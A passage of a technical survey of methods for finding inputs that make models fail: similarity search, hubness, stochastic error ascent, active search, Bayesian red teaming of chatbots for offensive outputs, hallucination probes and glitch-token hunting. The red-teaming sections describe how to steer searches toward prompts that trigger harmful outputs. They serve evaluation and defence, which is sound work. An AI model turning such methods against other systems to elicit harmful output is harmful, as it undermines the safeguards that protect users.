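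The developer can measure these losses by running some queries with both the exact search and the shortcut, then counting how many of the exact top matches the shortcut returns. If it returns 95% of them and triggers are no harder to find than other matches, a search that would have found 40 triggers finds about 38. That loss is small compared with the uncertainty about whether similar vectors mean similar failures. The check should use the developer's real queries, because a difference of means or a probe may not resemble any text's vector, and an index that works well for ordinary texts can do worse on such queries.

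### Testing costs and new model versions

Once the vectors exist, each new query takes very little compute. Testing the candidates takes more work, mainly because someone has to judge the answers. A person who needs half a minute per answer would take about 42 hours to judge five answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Judging 150 answers per prompt, the number Broadwater and Broadwater used in their longer run, would take 1,250 hours.

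The search also saves the most work in judging. If the developer skipped the search and generated one answer to each of the million prompts, the answers would total about 215 million tokens at the average length in LMSYS-Chat-1M, three times as many as the prompts. Generating tokens uses chips less efficiently than reading them, but with a small model this is still affordable. Judging a million answers by hand, however, would take over 8,000 hours. If a cheap and reliable automated judge exists for the failure in question, testing every prompt once may be better for a log of this size. The search becomes more valuable when the corpus is larger, the answers are longer or the failures need many repeated tests.

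When the target model changes, the developer has to recompute the activations and their average, then rebuild the index and any probes. The developer also has to retest the seeds, since the new model may no longer fail on them. Goodfire used vectors from an earlier version of OLMo, which suggests that old activations can sometimes remain useful for a while, but the developer would have to check this by comparing them with exact results from the new model on a sample.

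### Texts that are close to everything

In high-dimensional spaces, a few items, called hubs, can be among the nearest neighbours of very many others. This is called hubness. If we list the ten nearest neighbours of each text in a corpus, the average text appears on ten lists, but a hub may appear on thousands and many texts may appear on none.

Cosine similarity illustrates part of the cause. If all vectors are scaled to length 1 and m is their average, the average cosine between a text x and the corpus is x · m, so a text whose vector points in the same direction as m is fairly similar to everything. In high dimensions, the cosines between unrelated texts tend to bunch together, so even this small advantage can put a text at the top of many rankings.

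A hub that is not a trigger wastes a test each time a search returns it. The opposite problem, a trigger that is on no other input's list of neighbours, is harder to notice. A search from any single seed in the corpus will miss it unless the developer looks further down the ranking.

Centring the vectors reduces hubness because it removes most of m. The developer can also subtract each text's average similarity to a random sample from its score. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.62 with the seed and an average cosine of 0.55 with random texts, while a more specific match has 0.58 and 0.20. The hub ranks first on the raw scores, but subtraction leaves it with 0.07 and the specific match with 0.38.

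### What one vector per text cannot represent

Vectors of a fixed length also limit which sets of texts a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a corpus of n texts in which every possible set of k texts has a query that ranks it on top. The k texts must all score at least 2γ higher than any other text. They proved that the vectors then need at least d numbers, where

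d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

and C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k texts. The proof is geometric. Each set needs its own query, and the required gap in scores forces any two of these queries to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the larger ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there cannot be more queries than that.

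For sets of ten from a million texts and γ = 0.1, the bound is 52 numbers. For sets of 1,000 it is 3,296, but a margin of 0.1 is impossible for sets that large. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest possible margin for sets of k texts is about 1/(2√k), or 0.016 for k = 1,000, however long the vectors are. At a margin of 0.01, the formula of Weller and colleagues gives about 1,700 numbers for sets of 1,000, fewer than many models' activations have. If any positive margin is acceptable, 2k + 1 numbers are enough, though the margin can then be far too small to survive rounding.

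The theorem is therefore not much of an obstacle to finding failures, because the developer only needs queries for the sets of texts that trigger failures, not for every possible set. Unrelated failure families may still need separate queries.

Real encoders fall well short of what the geometry allows. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and 1,000 queries, each asking who likes a certain thing and having two right answers. Leading embedding models, with vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, struggled to place even 20% of the right answers in the top 100. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the best model placed less than 60% of the right answers in the top two. Yet 12 numbers per text were enough when the researchers optimised the vectors directly for this smaller version, so vector length was not what limited the models.

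*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) separates problems with the query from problems with the corpus vectors by holding the corpus vectors fixed and considering the highest recall any query vector could reach. A developer with enough confirmed triggers can try something similar by fitting a query vector to some of them and checking where the others rank. If the others rank low, the corpus vectors may be the problem.

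Other kinds of search can make up for some of this. Keyword search came close to a perfect score on the full LIMIT test, but did badly on a version that replaced words with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, answered all 1,000 queries correctly after reading the 46 descriptions. Reading a whole corpus this way would cost too much, but a developer could have a model read only the top few thousand matches.

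### Five billion images and a human guide

AdaVision, Gao and colleagues' tool for image models, is an early example of a failure search at this scale. It searches LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images. The user starts with a topic, such as "stop sign", and marks which of the first images the target model gets wrong. The tool then blends the external embeddings of the topic's text and up to three marked images, mostly failures, and searches again. A small classifier trained on the user's marks moves likely failures to the top.

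Gao and colleagues compared it with two versions of Domino, which automatically groups a model's errors and captions each group. The two versions wrote their captions differently. The comparison covered six kinds of object, with up to five topics per object from each method, and two image classifiers, ViT-H/14 and the older ResNet-50. For each topic, they used its name to fetch new images and labelled the first 50 that fitted.

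| Source of the images | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain topic ("a photo of" the object) | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet, a standard test set | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| Domino, first version | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino, second version | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |

ViT-H/14 failed 21 times as often on AdaVision's topics as on the plain ones. AdaVision's users had looked for failures only in ViT-H/14, but many of the same topics were also hard for ResNet-50.

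The comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity search, because a person chose and refined AdaVision's topics and the researchers kept the five with the most failures for each object. Domino had no such help, though the researchers dropped its many nonsensical topics before calculating the rates. In a cleaner experiment on 12 broad topics, with the same encoder and 100 images per topic, searching near known failures found significantly more failures than searching by the topic's name alone. The advantage appeared once the search had found its first few failures. In the user study, 12 of 40 people found at least two separate bugs with the full tool in 15 to 20 minutes, compared with one of 40 when the tool could not adapt to what they had found.

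## Testing the matches and searching again, shown on factual errors

AdaVision relies on a person to mark which images are failures. An automated search has to make this decision itself, and each mistake affects what it tests next. If the developer's search accepts a harmless prompt as a failure and adds it to the seeds, the next round will test that prompt's neighbours.

### Confirming a failure

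One bad answer shows that the target model can fail on a prompt, but not how often. The developer can ask for several answers and require a minimum number of failures, such as two in ten. A prompt with a 50% failure rate meets this requirement 99% of the time, compared with 26% of the time for a prompt with a 10% failure rate and 0.4% for one with a 1% failure rate. The requirement produces reliable seeds but discards rare failures, which still matter if many people use the model. The developer can record every failure and use only the repeatable ones as seeds.

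With factual questions, repeated answers also show whether the model is guessing. Semantic entropy measures this by sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers that agree give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. But a model that gives the same wrong date every time also scores 0, so the developer still needs to check the answers against a reliable source.

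Rephrasing the question helps show whether the model doesn't know the fact or was thrown off by the wording. Hu and colleagues' experiment with the order of answer options showed that an apparent gap in knowledge can be caused by the question's format. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) are different because the wording itself may cause the failure. The original jailbreak is still a trigger even if a rephrased version no longer works.

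A judge that can look things up still makes mistakes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label the names, dates and citations in other models' answers as supported or not. A person who independently labelled 50 of these items agreed with 84% of the labels, though with so few items the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The judge caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

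With these error rates, most flags are wrong when few of the items are false:

| Share of items that are false | Correct flags per 1,000 items | Wrong flags per 1,000 items | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 156 | 5% |
| 10% | 81 | 142 | 36% |
| 50% | 403 | 79 | 84% |

Flags are least reliable in the first rounds, when the search has found few real failures and each new seed has the most influence. Requiring two judges to agree would raise the figure in the middle row from 36% to 74% if their errors were independent, but the search would miss more real failures. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, though, so it's worth having a person check the early seeds.

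### How stochastic error ascent works

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents stochastic error ascent (SEA), a method that automates the whole loop for factual errors. SEA searches 28.8 million paragraphs from 7.1 million Wikipedia articles for facts that the target model gets wrong. Its vectors come from mGTE, an external encoder, so it doesn't use the target model's activations.

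SEA has GPT-4o turn each paragraph it tests into multiple-choice questions, with several wordings of each. The search then runs as follows:

1. Choose 40 paragraphs at random from Wikipedia's 13 top-level categories. The search needs no seeds to start.
2. Ask the target model 25 questions about each paragraph and calculate the share it gets wrong.
3. Mark every paragraph with an error rate above 50% as a "source error". Remove it from the pool, so that the search cannot go round in circles.
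4. Link each source error to the similar ones found in the next round. If the average error rate among all the paragraphs that descend from a source is below 50%, stop using that source as a seed.
5. For each remaining source, retrieve the 50 most similar paragraphs by cosine similarity.
6. Pick 40 of the retrieved paragraphs at random and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

With 20 sources, step 5 can return up to 1,000 paragraphs. Testing only the 40 closest might mean testing many paragraphs about nearly the same thing. The random choice in step 6 makes this less likely.

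The 50% threshold is strict because a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest from four options gets only 50% wrong on average. But with 25 questions, a paragraph can exceed the threshold by chance. If the questions were independent, a paragraph with a true error rate of 38% would do so about 11% of the time. This happens more often when questions reword one another, because they are then not independent. Step 4 offers some protection, because a paragraph that exceeded the threshold by chance is less likely to lead to others with high error rates.

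Each round uses 1,000 answers from the target model. A budget of 20,000 answers allows 20 rounds and at most 800 paragraphs, or 0.003% of the corpus.

### What SEA found

Song and colleagues ran SEA on eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The most direct evidence that the search works is a comparison with a version that chose paragraphs at random instead of by similarity. The error rate barely increased over 20 rounds with random selection, while it rose with the full method. The full method's cumulative error rate, which covers all questions asked so far, eventually levelled off, so the questions in later rounds were no longer much harder than those in earlier ones.

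SEA found errors at a higher rate than AutoBencher, which builds difficult tests by starting from a topic and repeatedly retrieving related pages. On average, the models got 38% of SEA's questions wrong, compared with 30% of AutoBencher's. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 42% and 26%. Each error cost $0.006 to find with SEA and $0.054 with AutoBencher. Part of SEA's advantage may come from running a separate search for each model, whereas every model answered the same 2,000 AutoBencher questions.

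Song and colleagues claim that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), in which a language model invents tasks without using a corpus. However, they counted failed tasks for ACD and source errors, each of which is a paragraph, for SEA, so the ratio compares different things. The largest ratio they report for a single model is about 56, for DeepSeek-V3. The comparison leaves out o1-mini because ACD's prompts violated OpenAI's usage policy.

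The cost comparison has a similar problem. ACD cost $3.595 per error, 599 times as much as SEA, but SEA's $0.006 appears to be the cost of one wrong answer. SEA cost roughly $0.16 per source error, the unit used in the 40.7-fold claim. Using that figure reduces the ratio to about 22, though the ratio still compares paragraphs with tasks.

Another doubt is whether the questions are sound. Five students checked 1,000 of them against the Wikipedia paragraphs and found that every official answer was correct. Yet when Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the source passage along with 1,000 questions that models had missed, it got only 28.6% right, barely better than guessing. They suggest that what the model had memorised conflicted with the passage. Faulty questions could also explain the result, but about a quarter of all SEA's questions would have to be faulty, which is hard to reconcile with the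 students' check. The students confirmed that each official answer was in the passage, but that alone would not rule out questions with a second defensible answer.

Song and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which questions a target model would get wrong. Its accuracy was only 66% to 68%. If 38% of the questions were failures, always predicting that the target model would be right would score 62%. The text of a question therefore seems to contain a little information about whether a model will fail. That can be enough for a search, which only has to do better than random testing, but it only weakly supports the idea that similar texts fail together.

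Newer models have since replaced all eight that Song and colleagues tested, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The experiment with random selection is still useful evidence about the method.

### Staying near known failures or looking elsewhere

After its first 40 paragraphs, SEA searches only near errors it has already found. A kind of failure that affects 1% of Wikipedia paragraphs has a 67% chance of not appearing in that first sample. The search may still reach it later through a chain of similar paragraphs, but nothing in the method directs it to unexplored subjects.

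Active search is the mathematical study of this choice between exploiting known clusters and exploring new ones. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, consider a searcher who can test a fixed number of items and wants to find as many targets as possible. When only one test is left, the searcher should choose the item most likely to be a target. Earlier, choosing the most likely item can be a mistake, because a test also provides information about other items.

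Their example has three items and two tests. Items A and B are either both targets or both not, with probability ε of being targets. Item C is unrelated and has a higher probability, δ. A greedy searcher tests C first and then A or B, and finds δ + ε targets on average. The alternative is to test A first. If A is a target, the searcher tests B and finds two. If not, the searcher moves on to C. The expected number is

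2ε + (1 − ε)δ

This is higher than the greedy result by ε(1 − δ). With ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.3, the greedy searcher finds 0.55 targets on average and the other searcher finds 0.725, even though A was less likely than C to be a target. A prompt from a large, untested cluster can therefore be a better choice for the developer than an isolated prompt with a slightly higher chance of failure.

Garnett and colleagues estimated the probabilities from nearest neighbours:

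P(x is a target) = (0.1 + number of x's tested neighbours that are targets) / (1 + number of x's tested neighbours)

A prompt with four tested neighbours, three of which failed, scores 3.1/5, or 0.62. A prompt with no tested neighbours scores 0.1, and one with four neighbours that all passed scores 0.02. Untested areas therefore rank above areas where every tested prompt has passed.

Garnett and colleagues tried this on a network of 38,079 scientific papers, looking for those from one machine-learning conference. With 500 tests, the greedy search found 167 on average, looking two steps ahead found 180, and looking three steps ahead found 187. Random testing would find about 29, so most of the gain over it came from using the neighbours at all. They proved that looking further ahead can improve results by any factor in specially constructed cases, but here looking three steps ahead found 12%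 more than the greedy search. Looking ahead also takes much more computation. A three-step decision took 15 seconds with a shortcut that rules out most candidates, and would have taken about 146 days without it.

All these searches treat every target as equally valuable, so they can spend the whole budget on one family. Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, show this in a toy problem with five clusters of targets, where a leading method took too many from the cluster that was easiest to find. Their solution is to give each further discovery in the same class less value. If the search has found m_c targets in class c, the total value is

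Σ ln(m_c + 1)

The first failure in a new family adds ln 2, or 0.69, while the 41st in a known family adds ln(42/41), or 0.024. So with one test left, a prompt that might belong to a new family is the better choice even if it is 28 times less likely to fail than one from the known family. To use this rule, the developer must sort failures into families during the search and estimate the chance that an untested prompt belongs to each one. Nguyen and Garnett also proved that no reasonably fast method can guarantee results within any fixed factor of the best possible, so practical methods rely on approximations.

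### Red teaming with a fixed pool of prompts

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a related approach in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* to make chatbots produce offensive answers. Bayesian red teaming (BRT) starts with random prompts from a fixed pool, and an automated judge scores each exchange from −1 to 1, with scores above 0 counting as failures. BRT then fits a Gaussian process to the scores, a statistical model that gives every untested prompt a predicted score and an uncertainty. The prediction depends most on the scores of nearby tested prompts, as measured by an external embedding, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the tested prompts.

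BRT chooses the prompts with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a score would exceed a reference level, counting shortfalls as zero. Suppose the reference level is 0 and there are two untested prompts. The first has a predicted score of −0.1 and an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.05, so it will almost certainly pass, and its expected improvement is 0.0004. The second has a lower predicted score, −0.3, but its uncertainty is 0.5, which raises its expected improvement to 0.084, so BRT would test it instead. BRT also subtracts a penalty for word overlap with earlier triggers, to avoid collecting copies.

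Lee and colleagues tested this on BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot, with 20,000 prompts from each of five pools. An obvious alternative is to run the judge on the prompts and test the most offensive first. The table shows the percentage of tested prompts that triggered a failure.

| Pool | Random | BRT | Most offensive first | BRT with offensiveness scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
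| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 |

BRT's lift over random testing was between 2 and 13. In the Bloom pool of a million prompts, it found about 2,060 of an estimated 8,000 triggers, a recall of 26%, after testing 2% of the pool. But testing the most offensive prompts first did better than BRT in three of the five pools, and far better in the OPT-66B pool. A developer should therefore try a simple ranking like this before building a similarity search, and report lift over both that ranking and random testing.

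The judge may have favoured the simpler method because it scored the prompt and the answer together, so an offensive prompt could raise the score even if the answer was harmless. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by removing offensive prompts from two pools. In the filtered Bloom pool, the version of BRT that used offensiveness scores reached 6.4%, compared with 3.1% for the simpler ranking and 0.6% for random testing. In the filtered ConvAI2 pool, both methods reached 3.4%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the automated judge can flag harmless answers, and they suggest using a stricter threshold or a limited number of human ratings.

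They also tested a version of BRT that replaces words in the prompts. It found many more failures, but it no longer searches a fixed corpus.

### Looking for groups of failures

A search can also target failure families directly. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, did this for image classifiers, using vectors of 512 numbers from the classifier's own activations. They linked two images if each was among the other's nearest neighbours. This limits the influence of hubs, because an image that appears on thousands of neighbour lists can link only to the few images on its own list. They defined a "failure pattern" as a connected group of at least ten misclassified images. In one dataset, the patterns included tilted photographs and pictures with dark backgrounds.

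Their search also uses a Gaussian process to estimate how likely each untested image is to be an error. Once it confirms a pattern, it treats its images as if the classifier had labelled them correctly. This lowers the estimates for neighbouring images, so the search moves elsewhere. SEA has no equivalent step, so a productive source keeps attracting tests.

A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the search favours variety over likely errors. Nguyen and Nguyen compared five settings on 15 datasets of about 6,000 images each. The table gives the average share of patterns found.

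| Method | After labelling 10% of images | After labelling 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1% | 6% |
| Likely errors only (0) | 24% | 33% |
| Mostly likely errors (0.25) | 17% | 28% |
| Equal weight (0.5) | 17% | 31% |
| Mostly variety (0.75) | 14% | 24% |
| Variety only (1) | 0% | 7% |

Variety alone did about as badly as random choice, because confirming a pattern takes ten errors in the same area. The differences among the other four settings were small compared with the variation between datasets. In the five datasets where the largest share of errors belonged to some pattern, equal weight found 52% of the patterns after 20% of the labels, compared with 38% for likely errors only. In the five where isolated errors were most common, equal weight found 14% and likely errors only found 29%. The developer will not usually know in advance which case applies.

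These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Nguyen and Nguyen defined the patterns by closeness in the same activations that the search used. Errors with a common cause but dissimilar activations would not count as a pattern, so missing them would not lower the search's score. The minimum of ten also excludes families with fewer examples in the corpus, however serious their failures.

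### What activations could add for hallucinations

SEA needs 25 questions and answers to get any information about a paragraph. With an open model, the developer might find an earlier sign in the activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such signs in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

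They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on the last token of one kind of name but not the other. For each feature, they subtracted the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did. To find a general feature, they chose the one with the highest minimum score across the four subjects. The feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and an invented Beatles song, while the feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers, as in many of the tests by Skean and colleagues.

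These features also influence what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for unknown names, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the feature for known names made the model invent facts about a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. The features seem to work partly through attention, the process by which a model moves information between tokens. The feature for unknown names reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it.

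A developer could use such a feature to rank subjects before writing any questions. A ten-token prompt for each of Wikipedia's 7.1 million articles makes 71 million tokens, which an 8-billion-parameter model could process on one H100 in under an hour at the speed assumed earlier. But an unfamiliar name often leads to a refusal, which is usually the right response. So the search would need to find names the model doesn't recognise but answers questions about anyway.

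Another feature, found by Ferrando and colleagues in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.732. They removed the questions the model refused and measured the feature just before each remaining answer. The feature also responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation". If its scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width and failures are rare, testing the top tenth of a corpus ranked by this feature would find about a third of the inputs that cause failures, 3.4 times as many as testing a random tenth. This conversion is rough, and the questions all followed simple templates about a few kinds of entity.

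Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on the model's answers instead of its prompts. It uses each token's activations to recognise made-up names, dates and citations, and its training labels came from Claude's web searches. An item's score is that of its highest-scoring token, because the error may be in only one token, such as the last digits of a year. For Llama-3.3-70B's long answers, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87, or 0.90 when the researchers also trained small additions to the model itself. Semantic entropy adapted to long answers reached 0.71, although it requires generating several answers instead of one.

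These scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors. Obeso and colleagues also counted an item as made up if Claude could not find enough information about it, so the probes may have learned to flag obscure but true details. But the probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which they were not trained on, and this suggests that they respond to more than obscure names.

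A probe trained on one model also worked on text written by other models. This is useful for a developer whose target model is closed, because they could run its answers through an open model and use the probe to flag likely hallucinations. But it also means the probe relies partly on properties of the text that any capable model can detect, not only on the target model's knowledge. The target model's own activations may therefore add less than the high scores suggest.

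In a search like SEA, the probe would work best as a first filter that needs little compute, followed by a web search or a human check. The 2025 follow-up *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* trained linear probes and small neural networks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same kind of labels. The linear probe's precision was 88% on one test set but only 30% and 40% on two others, where most of its flags were false alarms. If SEA used those flags as seeds without checking them, more than half of its next searches would start from correct statements.

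## Glitch tokens, where every input can be checked

A search's recall is usually unknown, but researchers can measure it for glitch tokens. A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave strangely, often by leaving it unable to repeat the token. A vocabulary usually has between 32,000 and 260,000 entries, so researchers can test them all and calculate what share of the glitch tokens a search found.

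*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". When a user wrote "fort awesome", the model described an icon library. Without the space, the text became a single token, and the model described a game about building forts.

### Tokens the model barely saw in training

Developers build the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, often from different data. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data can therefore become a token even if it rarely appears in the model's training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to one document that repeated a very long variable name.

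Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. "TheNitrome" is a GPT-2 token because it was a step towards the username "TheNitromeFan", but it rarely occurs on its own. Such tokens become more common when a developer reuses a tokenizer with new training data. Land and Bartolo tested 999 candidates in each of two models that use GPT-2's tokenizer. They confirmed 49 in GPT-2 Medium and 200 in GPT-J, whose training data differed more from the tokenizer's.

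When one of these tokens appears in a prompt, the model looks up a vector that training has barely changed, so its layers start from something close to noise. The output can be an unrelated word, random characters or endless repetition. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat " davidjl", and it returned "justice".

### Why unused tokens point the same way

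A model has an input vector for each token, which it looks up when reading, and an output vector, which it uses when predicting the next token. Let h be the model's last activation vector before a prediction and eᵢ the output vector of token i. The model gives token i the score eᵢ · h and converts all the scores into probabilities pᵢ. In the simplest kind of training, each step then changes the output vectors as follows:

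eᵢ ← eᵢ − η(pᵢ − yᵢ)h

Here η is the step size, and yᵢ is 1 if token i was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. A token that occurs in the training data moves towards h each time it is correct. An unused token is never correct, so every step moves it away from h by ηpᵢh. All the unused tokens move away from the same activations by similar amounts, and after many steps this shared movement outweighs their random starting positions.

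Suppose two unused tokens start at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), with a cosine of −0.71. If training subtracts (2, 1) from both, they end at (−1.9, −1) and (−2.1, −0.9), with a cosine above 0.99. Land and Bartolo treat this explanation as a working hypothesis, but it gives a reason to expect tokens with similar vectors to fail in similar ways.

Their search works as follows:

1. Choose some tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later use or bytes that never occur in valid text.
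2. Average their output vectors to get a reference vector u.
3. Rank the vocabulary by cosine distance, 1 − cos(eᵢ, u), with the smallest distance first.
4. Test the top 2%.

The known unused tokens act as seeds, although nobody has to see the model fail on them first. The vectors are part of the target model's weights, so the ranking requires no activations or external encoder.

The test uses three prompts with repetitive patterns that make a normal token very likely to come next. A token counts as a confirmed failure if its highest probability across the three prompts is below 1%. The test needs no human or automated judge.

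### Exact recall on OLMo

Land and Bartolo ran the test on 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7, an open 7-billion-parameter model, after excluding tokens they could not put into a prompt. The full check confirmed 191 glitch tokens, a base rate of 0.39%. The top 2% of their ranking, 993 tokens, contained 175 of these 191.

- Precision: 175/993 = 17.6%
- Recall: 175/191 = 92%
- Lift: 17.6%/0.39% = 46

A perfect ranking would have placed all 191 in the top 2%, for a lift of 50, so this ranking's lift was close to the maximum. The paper's main results table lists 178 confirmed tokens instead of 175, which would raise recall to 93%.

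However, this ranking used the length of each token's input vector, not its similarity to known failures. Land and Bartolo rank tokens this way in models that, like OLMo, have separate input and output vectors. Length helps identify unused tokens because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The input vectors of tokens in the training text also receive other updates, but an unused token's input vector only shrinks. If each step removes 0.001% of its length, 0.7% remains after 500,000 steps.

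OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred in it. Both the input lengths and the distances from the unused tokens correlated strongly with these counts, even among common tokens. Both rankings therefore mostly measure how little the model trained on a token.

### What the seeds add

Some models have tied embeddings and use the same vector for a token's input and output. The output updates change this vector at every step, so an unused token's vector does not simply shrink. For these models, Land and Bartolo used the seed-based ranking. They confirmed 3,161 of 5,117 candidates in Gemma 2B and 306 of 5,012 in Command R.

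Those are precisions of 62% and 6%, but the recall is unknown because the researchers tested only the top 2%. Most of Gemma 2B's candidates were confirmed, so there were probably many more glitch tokens further down the ranking. A fixed cutoff of 2% suits a model with 191 glitch tokens better than one with several thousand.

Land and Bartolo compared the rankings on seven models. The table shows how many candidates in each ranking's top 2% passed the test. The centred version subtracts the average vector of the whole vocabulary first.

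| Model | Candidates tested | Closest to unused tokens | Closest, after centring | Shortest input vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 3,310 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 802 | – |
| Command R | 5,012 | 306 | 302 | – |
| Command R+ | 5,012 | 75 | 79 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | 999 | 49 | 49 | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 637 | 63 | 54 | 53 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 177 | 178 | 175 |

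Only the last two rows compare similarity with a plain anomaly score. The seeds found two more tokens in OLMo and ten more in Mistral, or 19% more. This is weak evidence that similarity adds anything when a simple score is available. Seeds are more useful for models with tied embeddings, where the length ranking does not apply.

Centring made little difference in most models and lost nine tokens in Mistral. Land and Bartolo concluded that it gave no consistent improvement. This result covers only vocabulary vectors and one kind of failure, so centring may still help when the developer compares the activations of whole prompts.

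### Following clusters

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether failures lie close together. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and divides the network into clusters. It tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster, keeps the clusters that appear to contain glitch tokens, and repeats the process on those. When a round removes no clusters, it reports all the remaining tokens as glitch tokens.

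Li and colleagues counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Across eight models, GlitchHunter averaged 99.44% precision and 63.20% recall. It took 73 minutes on average, compared with about six hours for testing the whole vocabulary.

The exact recall figures are doubtful because the baseline result is too low. As a baseline, the researchers drew a random half of each vocabulary, which should contain about half of the glitch tokens, but they report an average recall of 39%, and close to that for every model. Either the draw was not a true random half or the count of glitch tokens included some that could not be drawn.

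Li and colleagues also found that Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, which use the same tokenizer, shared only 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of about a third. An external encoder could not predict these differences, because its vectors do not depend on the target model.

### Following gradients

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for uncertainty instead of resemblance to known failures. It prompts the model to repeat a token t and measures H(t), the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but it uses the probabilities of the possible next tokens instead of the shares of answers.

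Measuring the entropy of every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner instead measures it for one token c and estimates it for the 32 nearest neighbours in the embedding space, using the gradient, which gives the rate at which entropy changes as the vector moves:

H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e_c)

Here eₜ and e_c are the input vectors of tokens t and c. If the entropy at c is 3.0, the gradient is (2, −1) and a neighbour is offset from c by (0.1, −0.2), the neighbour's estimated entropy is 3.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.4. GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and repeats.

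Searching only among neighbouring tokens keeps the estimates accurate, because a straight-line approximation gets worse with distance. Gradient searches over whole prompts often use the same approximation across the entire vocabulary. When Wu and colleagues removed the restriction to neighbours, GlitchMiner found far fewer glitch tokens. GlitchMiner did about equally well when it started from random tokens, so it does not need a known failure to start from.

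Wu and colleagues compared three methods on ten models. They counted a token as a glitch only if none of their three prompts got the model to repeat it. "Magikarp" is their name for Land and Bartolo's method. Each cell shows the number of glitch tokens found in the first 1,000 tests, then in the first 2,000.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25 / 56 | 664 / 935 | 568 / 1,164 |
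| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75 / 180 | 1,000 / 1,893 | 1,000 / 1,839 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61 / 126 | 100 / 186 | 319 / 532 |
| Average of all ten | 40.9 / 83.0 | 553.9 / 885.6 | 612.0 / 980.1 |

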